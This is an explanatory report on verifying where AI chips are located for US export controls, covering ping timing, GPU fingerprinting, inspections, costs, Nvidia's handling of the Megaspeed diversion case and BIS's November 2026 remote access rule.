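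Timing signals may be good enough for the Chip Security Act, since its June 2026 text only requires a mechanism to detect diversion to a destination of concern such as China. But they would not reveal a move from Johor to Batam without the necessary licence, for example. In 2024, IAPS similarly thought that showing a chip was outside restricted countries was feasible and probably worth doing as soon as possible, but that locating chips in general still had several unresolved problems.

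If the reply takes 40 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away by fibre, a range that includes much of China. But it may still be in Johor behind a congested connection. Delays vary a good deal across ordinary networks. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong blog post, describes a September 2024 test that pinged two large cloud services from British Columbia. Amazon's replies came back several times faster than Microsoft's. A verifier should treat a slow reply as a reason to repeat the test from a closer landmark, or to ask the operator about its network, before suspecting smuggling.

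Even a chip's exact location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with links to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that remote rental supplied about two-fifths of China's AI computing power before the November rule. Those rented chips would all have passed a location check. A working check needs only a modest network of servers and a firmware update, so the Tech Policy Press article's claim that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale is out of date.

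### Proving which chip replied

The timing calculation gives the distance to whatever device signed the reply, so the check is reliable only if no other device can sign with the chip's key. Nvidia protects the keys with its Confidential Compute security system, which it did not design to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a chip's owner has the access needed to attempt one. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead of a key.

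Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two graphics processors (GPUs). Tee and Happel's program reveals these differences by making a GPU's many parallel processing units race each other. In each unit, one thread, or stream of instructions, tries to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The value that the thread reads shows its place in the queue, and the order differs from chip to chip. After many rounds, the recorded values form a long list of numbers that serves as the chip's fingerprint.

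A single fingerprint would not work for repeated checks, because the operator could save and resend it. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, which decides which threads race and how long each waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program with many seeds before selling the chip and store the results. A landmark could later send one of the unused seeds, compare the answer with the stored one, and time the reply as in an ordinary ping.

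Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips that they rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's records and the other two as later checks, then matched each later fingerprint to the closest stored one. This method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs identified the right chip every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

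These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. If the single-run error rate of 1.2 percent stayed the same for a million chips, each round of checks would misidentify 12,000 of them. The true rate could be higher because a larger group contains more near matches. Tee and Happel expect the manufacturer would need to collect more fingerprints from each chip as the number of chips grows. They also say researchers must still find out whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, and whether an adversary could produce one without the real chip.

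Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, thousands of times longer than a signal takes to travel from Singapore to Johor. If the running time varied by just 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the maximum distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km at fibre speed, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel list a consistent running time among their requirements. Without a much shorter or steadier program, the fingerprint would confirm that the genuine chip is running but not its location.

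The manufacturer would also have to spend about 100 minutes fingerprinting each chip before it left the factory. Weekly checks for five years need 260 unused seeds, and each seed would take eight runs of 2.9 seconds, as in the test. Chips that customers already have would need to be registered on site by someone who was sure they were genuine. For at least the next few years, the key is the more practical way to identify a chip, and inspections will have to make up for its weaknesses.

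### Inspecting chips in person

An inspector can find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, which a ping cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS or an independent auditor would carry out a visit. The operator first sends in the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will show the inspectors round. On site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare them with the operator's equipment database. They take photographs marked with the time and place, then write a report listing any discrepancies. BIS has no system for accrediting auditors yet and would have to set one up.

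An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 5 percent are missing, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of noticing. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, so inspecting a large data center needn't take much longer than inspecting a small one. They hold only if the inspector picks the sample and can tell whether each chip is the right one.

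Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these show total shipments over time, not what is in the building today. The EAR's record-keeping rules require inventory logs only from data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must also report twice a year. For chips that went to Southeast Asia before the November 2026 rule, BIS may have even fewer records, since many of those sales needed no licence.

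The Super Micro indictment describes how an inspection can be faked. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test would be for the chip to sign a message with its key while the inspector watches, although this takes longer than reading a serial number. This would combine the two methods well, because a copied key is much less useful when an inspector is standing in front of the chip.

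Video is a cheaper substitute for a visit. Nuclear inspectors have for years used fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings to monitor material between visits, and a data center could install something similar. Or an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor says where to go and which racks to open. The main worry with both methods is that the video could be AI-generated, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted feeds, cameras whose identity can be verified, and unpredictable requests during the session. They rate video as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

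BIS could also make what Avellar and Grunewald call a random return request, choosing a serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Like the response time of a ping, the deadline limits how far away the chip can have been, though only very loosely. They argue that the disruption would be small because data centers replace broken chips anyway. In one group of 1,056 A100 and H100 processors, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. But removing a working chip is more disruptive than replacing a broken one, particularly in newer systems that link 72 processors in one rack, and customers would probably resist. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff.

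### CSET's comparison and the case for a central operator

Researchers have only recently compared these methods systematically. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study evaluates each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It ranks pings above other forms of geolocation, inventory management software, video inspections and mail-in inspections, which are much the same as return requests.

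Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to return requests, rating them highly effective. This makes little practical difference, because they and CSET arrive at nearly the same system, in which pings would run continuously and people would visit a site when the pings indicated a possible problem. Avellar and Grunewald would also add video checks between the pings and the visits, and reserve visits for high-risk exports.

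The Chip Security Act doesn't specify which company in the supply chain must do the checking. CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and reporting when it isn't there, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. This would solve a problem for suppliers, because if each seller kept its own records, four companies would be partly responsible for a chip that had passed through a distributor and two data centers.

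CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer running them would be looking for violations by its own customers, and each one it found could lose it future sales and bar it from servicing the chips. An outside operator would have less to lose from finding violations. However, its records would show where much of the world's AI computing power is located, which would make it an attractive target for hackers and might worry foreign customers as much as a government database would.

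CSET suggests that BIS let each responsible company choose its own method at first, instead of imposing this system immediately. Industry could then develop and test the options before BIS decides whether to require particular ones. The June 2026 text of the bill would allow this, though companies that had settled on a cheap method during the trial might later resist anything stricter.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but they find "significant shortcomings" that reduce the net value and that policymakers have largely overlooked. Avellar and Grunewald describe a weakness in pings, which begin only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A chip that disappears from a warehouse or freight terminal never sends a first reply. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*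 (Crouse, 2025) reports, citing a Reuters investigation, that American authorities have dealt with this in a few cases by hiding tracking devices in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. They could hardly do that for every shipment. A central registry could cover part of the gap by recording when each chip should first come online, so that someone follows up if it doesn't.

Pings are also least effective against the most capable opponents. IAPS thought in 2024 that pings would discourage most smugglers, but that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the pings. Those adversaries would include a state-backed buyer that wants tens of thousands of chips, but mostly not the small resellers who make up much of the trade.

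### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published in August 2026, estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, or roughly $8 million to $38 million over three years. They cite the 2024 report for these numbers, although its summary gives the total as less than $1 million.

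Nearly all of the difference comes from the landmarks. The lower figure would make sense for a small network, perhaps on servers rented from cloud companies, that only had to show that chips in a few risky places weren't in China. A system that covers most of the world's data center hubs needs many more landmarks, and somebody has to secure them and keep them running. CSET concluded in September 2026 that location verification has a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which fits the later estimate better. The early figure of under $1 million is more useful as a sign that the technology is cheap than as a budget.

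Even the higher estimate is small for this industry. Spread over a million chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The added cost matters more for cheaper products. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that his company looked into embedding location tracking in 2020 and found that it would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. Infineon chose to rely instead on cryptographic identification, which AI chips already have.

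In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections and concluded that the best system would probably use pings with a small number of inspections. This is largely because checking another thousand chips costs next to nothing once the landmarks exist, whereas inspectors must make another trip for each new data center, so the cost gap widens as companies install more chips. BIS also has few people to send, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million budget the administration has requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortage.

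The estimates for firmware and landmarks leave out the work of following up failed checks. If 1 percent of a million chips didn't respond in a given month, 10,000 would need follow-up, or a thousand for each of the ten extra employees that BIS would probably have under the Chip Security Act. Suppliers and data center operators would therefore do most of this work, which could easily cost them more than the pings.

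## Nvidia's checks on delivered chips at Megaspeed and other cloud companies

In 2025, Nvidia was visiting customers' data centers to check for delivered chips, when no law required it. The best-documented visits were to Megaspeed, a Singapore AI cloud company that runs Nvidia chips in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said repeatedly that it had found Megaspeed's chips where they should be, but in November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List, citing the risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no one has charged it with a crime.

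### What Megaspeed bought and who owns it

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 and took its present name in 2023, the same year it separated from a Chinese gaming company. On November 10, 2023, an entity owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, sold the company to its current Singaporean owner. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official Cloud Partner four days later, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, a timeline of Nvidia's statements about the company. Cloud Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

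Nvidia says its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every Cloud Partner before it receives any products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that the vetting of Megaspeed covered its engineering ability, its financing, its land and power, and a customer commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are good tests of whether a company can build a data center and fill it with paying customers, but a well-funded company set up to divert chips could also pass them. The Alibaba commitment counted in Megaspeed's favour because the US government had in practice let Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

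Megaspeed is usually said to have bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, imported between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studied chip smuggling through trade and corporate records, takes this figure from Bloomberg and The New York Times. Reuters found 110 approvals and transactions involving Megaspeed, worth about $13.3 billion, in internal records, but IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* cautions that these overlap and that some deals may never have gone through.

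C4ADS's own finding about Megaspeed is that it has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia had said in October 2025 that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements could be true, since a Singaporean shareholder can have business or family ties to China. The legal test is narrower than "ties" because it depends on where a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is. C4ADS has not shown that Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

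The smuggling that C4ADS documented is also separate from Megaspeed's purchases and far smaller. C4ADS traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and at least 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million. Together these are worth about 0.3 percent of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

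### Nvidia's count and the chips it missed

In October 2025, after reporters asked about Megaspeed, Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. The next month it told Bloomberg that it had visited Megaspeed's data centers at twelve sites in three countries and found everything in place, according to Infobae's *Nvidia sabía* (2026). In a Bloomberg interview in autumn 2026, Jensen Huang said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*.

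Nvidia said it had visited sites belonging to eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed equipment. Those two may not have connected Megaspeed with its subsidiaries, which rent space under their own names.

Bloomberg compared Malaysian and Indonesian import data with the inventory that Nvidia had given the US government, and found that the inventory left out about 50,000 chips, worth billions of dollars. The biggest gap was in Bianca boards, circuit boards that carry Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia went to separate Megaspeed warehouses and reported that the boards were there. Nvidia would not say how many it had found, or when and where Megaspeed planned to use the boards, which Megaspeed had imported more than six months earlier. According to The Business Times, it is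 unclear whether Nvidia knew about the warehouses before Bloomberg asked.

Jensen Huang's claim could still be literally true, because boards in a warehouse haven't been deployed. But that makes the claim much less reassuring, since uninstalled chips are the easiest to ship elsewhere.

Nvidia missed these chips because it had sold them to Megaspeed through hardware partners, the companies that build its processors into servers. Its staff could count the chips in a data center, but they needed a complete list of Megaspeed's purchases to know whether any were missing. An inspector who works only from the customer's own list or from Nvidia's direct sales can find every chip listed and still miss 50,000 others. The partners' sales records and the customs data could have supplied a complete list.

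### The unopened boxes and the "no sell" list

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, and American officials feared that Megaspeed could send it elsewhere after the inspection, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of New York Times reporting. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns on to Nvidia.

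Nvidia's own staff also came across boxes during a site visit in 2025. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that the staff had the impression Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside some of the boxes. In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list.

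When Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed that October, it said the US government had not asked it to restrict the company. This was accurate, but Nvidia did not mention the list or that it had restricted Megaspeed on its own initiative four months earlier.

Megaspeed also received chips despite the restriction. In November 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported 17,544 Blackwell chips, enough to fill about 240 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, as part of $787 million of shipments from one of Nvidia's assembly partners. Nvidia says it refuses to approve a sale when a partner names a blocked company as the buyer in a planned shipment. But Teter indicated in testimony that Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to its assembly partners. No public evidence so far shows that these imports were illegal. Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, and most chip sales to Malaysia needed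 no licence at the time.

A customer's refusal to open boxes is probably a red flag for the next sale, and a supplier that notices it should block indirect sales to that customer as well as its own. Nvidia took the unusual precaution of asking BIS for explicit permission before honouring Megaspeed's warranty and replacing failed parts, and BIS gave it. This was sensible under General Prohibition Ten, because a supplier that suspects diversion can't be sure which machines it may still repair.

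### What a count of delivered chips can prove

The accuracy of an inspection count depends on how inspectors identify the machines. When the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in 2024 to find out how its products were reaching China, Nvidia had the server makers Super Micro and Dell spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, citing The Information, reports that some buyers copied the serial numbers of servers with Nvidia chips onto other machines, and that some smugglers changed the number in a server's operating system. Five groups involved in smuggling said they had tried to evade Super Micro's recent inspections.

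A count of chips also goes out of date when servers move. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian landlords, told its lenders that another cloud company would take over the 68.4 megawatts of capacity set aside for Megaspeed. It was unclear what had happened to the AI servers that had been at Bridge's sites the previous autumn, and Nvidia would not say whether it had visited Megaspeed in the region in recent months, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that after the US listing another landlord, DayOne, told banks it would end Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease within 90 days. Evicting a tenant protects the landlord, but the servers then have to be moved, which creates an opportunity for diversion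 and means someone has to count them again when they arrive.

Reporters have had some success tracing chips found in China back towards their seller. In documents for a 96 million yuan loan, a Chinese company listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, so Bloomberg could not trace it further. The rack is strong evidence that Blackwell systems reach China, but nobody has shown publicly that it ever belonged to Megaspeed. If it did not, it has no bearing on the accuracy of Nvidia's count. A register of every sale and resale, like the one CSET wants a central operator to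 keep, could show within minutes whether Megaspeed ever owned the rack.

Even a full count of the chips would not show who uses them. Megaspeed agreed in January 2024 to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba. Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips that June, the same month Alibaba made a payment under the agreement. The New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix ran chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. In Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL calls reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" and says its co-location service provides only space, power, cooling and connectivity. A company that provides only these services may know that a server is in its building without knowing who is using it.

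### Investigations and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company together and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case, which had become criminal. The two departments described these steps in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. They announced no charges against Megaspeed, although they have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

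The work seems to have slowed in between. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a call from Teter to Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US chip export controls, in late summer 2025. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned that they had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other company. Later that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its efforts. It is unclear whether Teter asked for anything. BIS says it handles all enforcement "strictly by the book", but needing special permission to question Nvidia would make it difficult for BIS to check the company's count.

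On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. A Commerce official said all had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS will review licence applications under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba disputes the allegations against one of the seven, its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, and says it will challenge that listing.

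An Entity List decision requires much less evidence than a conviction. BIS said there was a "significant risk" of Megaspeed being or becoming involved in diversion, which can be true of a company that has never diverted anything. The main allegations have reached very different stages:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has Megaspeed diverted chips to China? | US criminal investigation under way; Megaspeed denies it; no charges |
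| Is there a significant risk that it has or will? | BIS says so and has listed the company |
| Did it make false declarations in Singapore? | Police are investigating Megaspeed and six people; no charges |
| Did its chips leave Malaysia illegally? | The trade ministry and customs are checking; no finding |
| Are there Blackwell systems at the Shanghai site? | Chinese loan documents describe them there; the supplier is unknown |

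Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that BIS had left "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to more foreign-made products, off Megaspeed's listing. He thought the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors, most of which come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that the worldwide foreign-direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips. That seems right, so the listing leaves a gap only for less powerful foreign-made chips.

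Megaspeed's defence relies heavily on inspections. In December 2025 it said that on-site reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* later reported the ministry's response that its visits were part of routine monitoring and did not clear anybody. Nvidia had relied on the absence of any US request to restrict Megaspeed. Neither the companies nor the governments had published a full inventory.

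Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. The inventory would be more useful than the earlier visits if the firm included the warehouses, started from the import records and published the totals.

Singapore's inquiry is narrower than the American one. Its authorities are examining whether servers bound for Malaysia went somewhere else after passing through Singapore, contrary to what exporters had declared. After the US listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was looking only at breaches of its own laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Megaspeed had said the Singapore investigation ended earlier in 2026 without action against the company, but the home affairs ministry says the investigation is continuing.

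### Fleet Intelligence: from optional software to a condition of business

Nvidia increasingly relies on its Fleet Intelligence software. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service that data center operators would install themselves to help keep their chips running well. The company stressed that its processors had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software became generally available in May 2026, free and still optional.

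The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia says the agent collects an inventory of the processors and their power use, temperature, workload levels, errors, and driver and firmware versions. The agent can't change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it sends. This information is useful to an operator with thousands of processors, which is one reason a customer might accept the software more readily than a tool that only tracks processors.

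The most important feature for export controls is attestation, a cryptographic check that a processor is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The processor signs measurements with a certificate stored on the device. The agent sends them to another Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A machine with a copied serial number would fail because it would lack the right certificate.

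Fleet Intelligence offers attestation, which is cryptographic proof that a processor is genuine, for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor processors from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but doesn't offer attestation for them. This is probably a limit of the service rather than the hardware, since developers have already built a rudimentary signed location check for the H100. Until Nvidia extends attestation to Hopper, inspectors will need to check older processors more closely, including at companies such as Megaspeed, which advertises both H100 and Blackwell systems.

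Attestation does not establish where a processor is. According to Nvidia's May description, customers can group machines by the site where they enrolled them, but these groupings are only as reliable as the enrolment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's tracking software estimates location from network delays, the timing method described earlier. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location in government audits.

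The software became mandatory for some customers in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. It was unclear whether existing partners had to enrol too. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, presumably including existing partners.

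Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data center processors. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the company has not said how many should be covered. The Information estimates that Megaspeed's network alone moved about 240,000 chips, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal*. If that is roughly right, the software covers fewer than half as many processors as passed through one customer's network.

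Fleet Intelligence would have solved only part of the Megaspeed problem. If the servers at Bridge Data Centres had been running its agent, Nvidia would have known the day they went offline and, with a working location check, roughly where they came back. But the boards in the warehouses would have sent nothing, because nobody had installed them. The software also cannot detect processors that the customer never enrols. To find those, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled processors with everything its partners had sold to that customer, which its physical count did not do.

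### Who receives the data, and what happens if a customer refuses

Reports differ on who verifies the hardware under the new requirement. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify the hardware's identity and location during BIS inspections. According to TecnoAndroid, customers use the software to prove the identity and location to BIS themselves. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier in November that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

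If Nvidia receives the data continuously, it will learn of suspicious chip movements early and will have to act on them. If customers produce the data only when BIS asks, Nvidia has fewer duties, but a diversion could go unnoticed for months. Foreign customers might prefer the second arrangement because they keep control of the record of where their chips are.

Nvidia has not disclosed a start date, an enforcement procedure or any penalty for customers who refuse. Its strongest sanction is probably to refuse the customer's next order. It can withhold Cloud Partner status or put the customer on its "no sell" list. It has much less power over delivered chips, because the agent can't switch them off and the customer can remove it. Refusing the next order works only if every server maker knows about the refusal, and apparently some didn't in Megaspeed's case.

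Nvidia also says it will continue to physically inspect products after delivery to check whether they are still at authorised locations. These inspections should cover some of what the software misses, particularly equipment in storage, if customers have to open their warehouses and boxes. It would have been useful in June 2025 to have a sales contract that gave Nvidia that right and allowed it to end supply through any partner if a customer refused.

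Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia has taken two stricter measures, removing half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and telling cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China. TechRadar's account of the November 30 announcement mentions neither, so both remain unconfirmed. The 51 percent requirement would at least address who uses the chips, but it would still let a neocloud sell almost half its services to Chinese customers. BIS's new remote access rule, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, would forbid many such arrangements whatever the percentage.

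### Compliance inside Nvidia

Nvidia announced management changes along with the software requirement. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board, and Nvidia is considering outside candidates. The chief security officer will report directly to the chief executive, and a new vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses risks from products and customers. The board had already set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

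The December 3 hearing showed why senior oversight was needed. Jensen Huang said he had known since 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. But he learned only "sometime later" that Nvidia had blocked the company, and couldn't remember when. He had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that he also didn't know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In November 2025, five months after the block, he had told Bloomberg Television that Nvidia had investigated every concern about diversion and found no diversion.

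After hearing Teter in private the day before, Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). His remark is a politician's summary of closed testimony, but it fits what Nvidia has admitted. The new compliance officer should make it harder for the chief executive to miss a decision like Teter's. Stopping the November 2025 shipments would have required something more routine, such as sending every assembly partner the names of blocked customers and requiring the partners to name the final buyer of each server.

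Those buyers are hard to trace through Nvidia's published accounts. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. It now reports sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so Singapore no longer appears as a separate line. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have asked Nvidia to explain by December 14, 2026, where the Singapore-billed chips went and how it recorded its sales to Megaspeed.

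## The November 2026 remote access rule and chips already installed

Even a perfect count of Megaspeed's chips would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting them, which the US government allowed in practice. That changed on November 19, 2026, when the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until January 19, 2027.

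BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted, which may be one reason several of its terms are unclear.

### What the new control covers

The rule's main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip if it knows the chip is going to a data center that gives, or will give, D:5 companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Here, a "D:5 company" is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

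The control applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, including those that American companies run. National Law Review (2026) points out that a chip in an American data center has not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting the same hardware in Virginia. No license exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

The rule has one exclusion, for computing power that D:5 companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese-owned shopping site could therefore rank its products on thousands of rented chips, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so a cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would not qualify.

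Under what are called de minimis provisions, the EAR do not normally cover foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. According to Holland & Knight, a company cannot rely on these provisions here if it has reason to know that the finished system will serve the restricted use. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a licence for particular items or customers, and that requirement applies regardless of what the company knows.

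### How much computing power passes the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 is just under 758, so 758 of them pass the threshold. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that passes 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
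| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This threshold is low for an AI company. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. If the roughly 240 racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary imported in November 2025 held B200s, they come to about 50 times the new threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, it will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

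BIS counts access, measured by the chips' peak performance, so renting 758 H100s for an afternoon seems to count the same as renting them for a year. Cloud companies move customers between machines all the time, so an operator may have trouble saying how many chips a customer can access on a given day. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises operators to find a reliable way to measure access across all their customers and to document the method.

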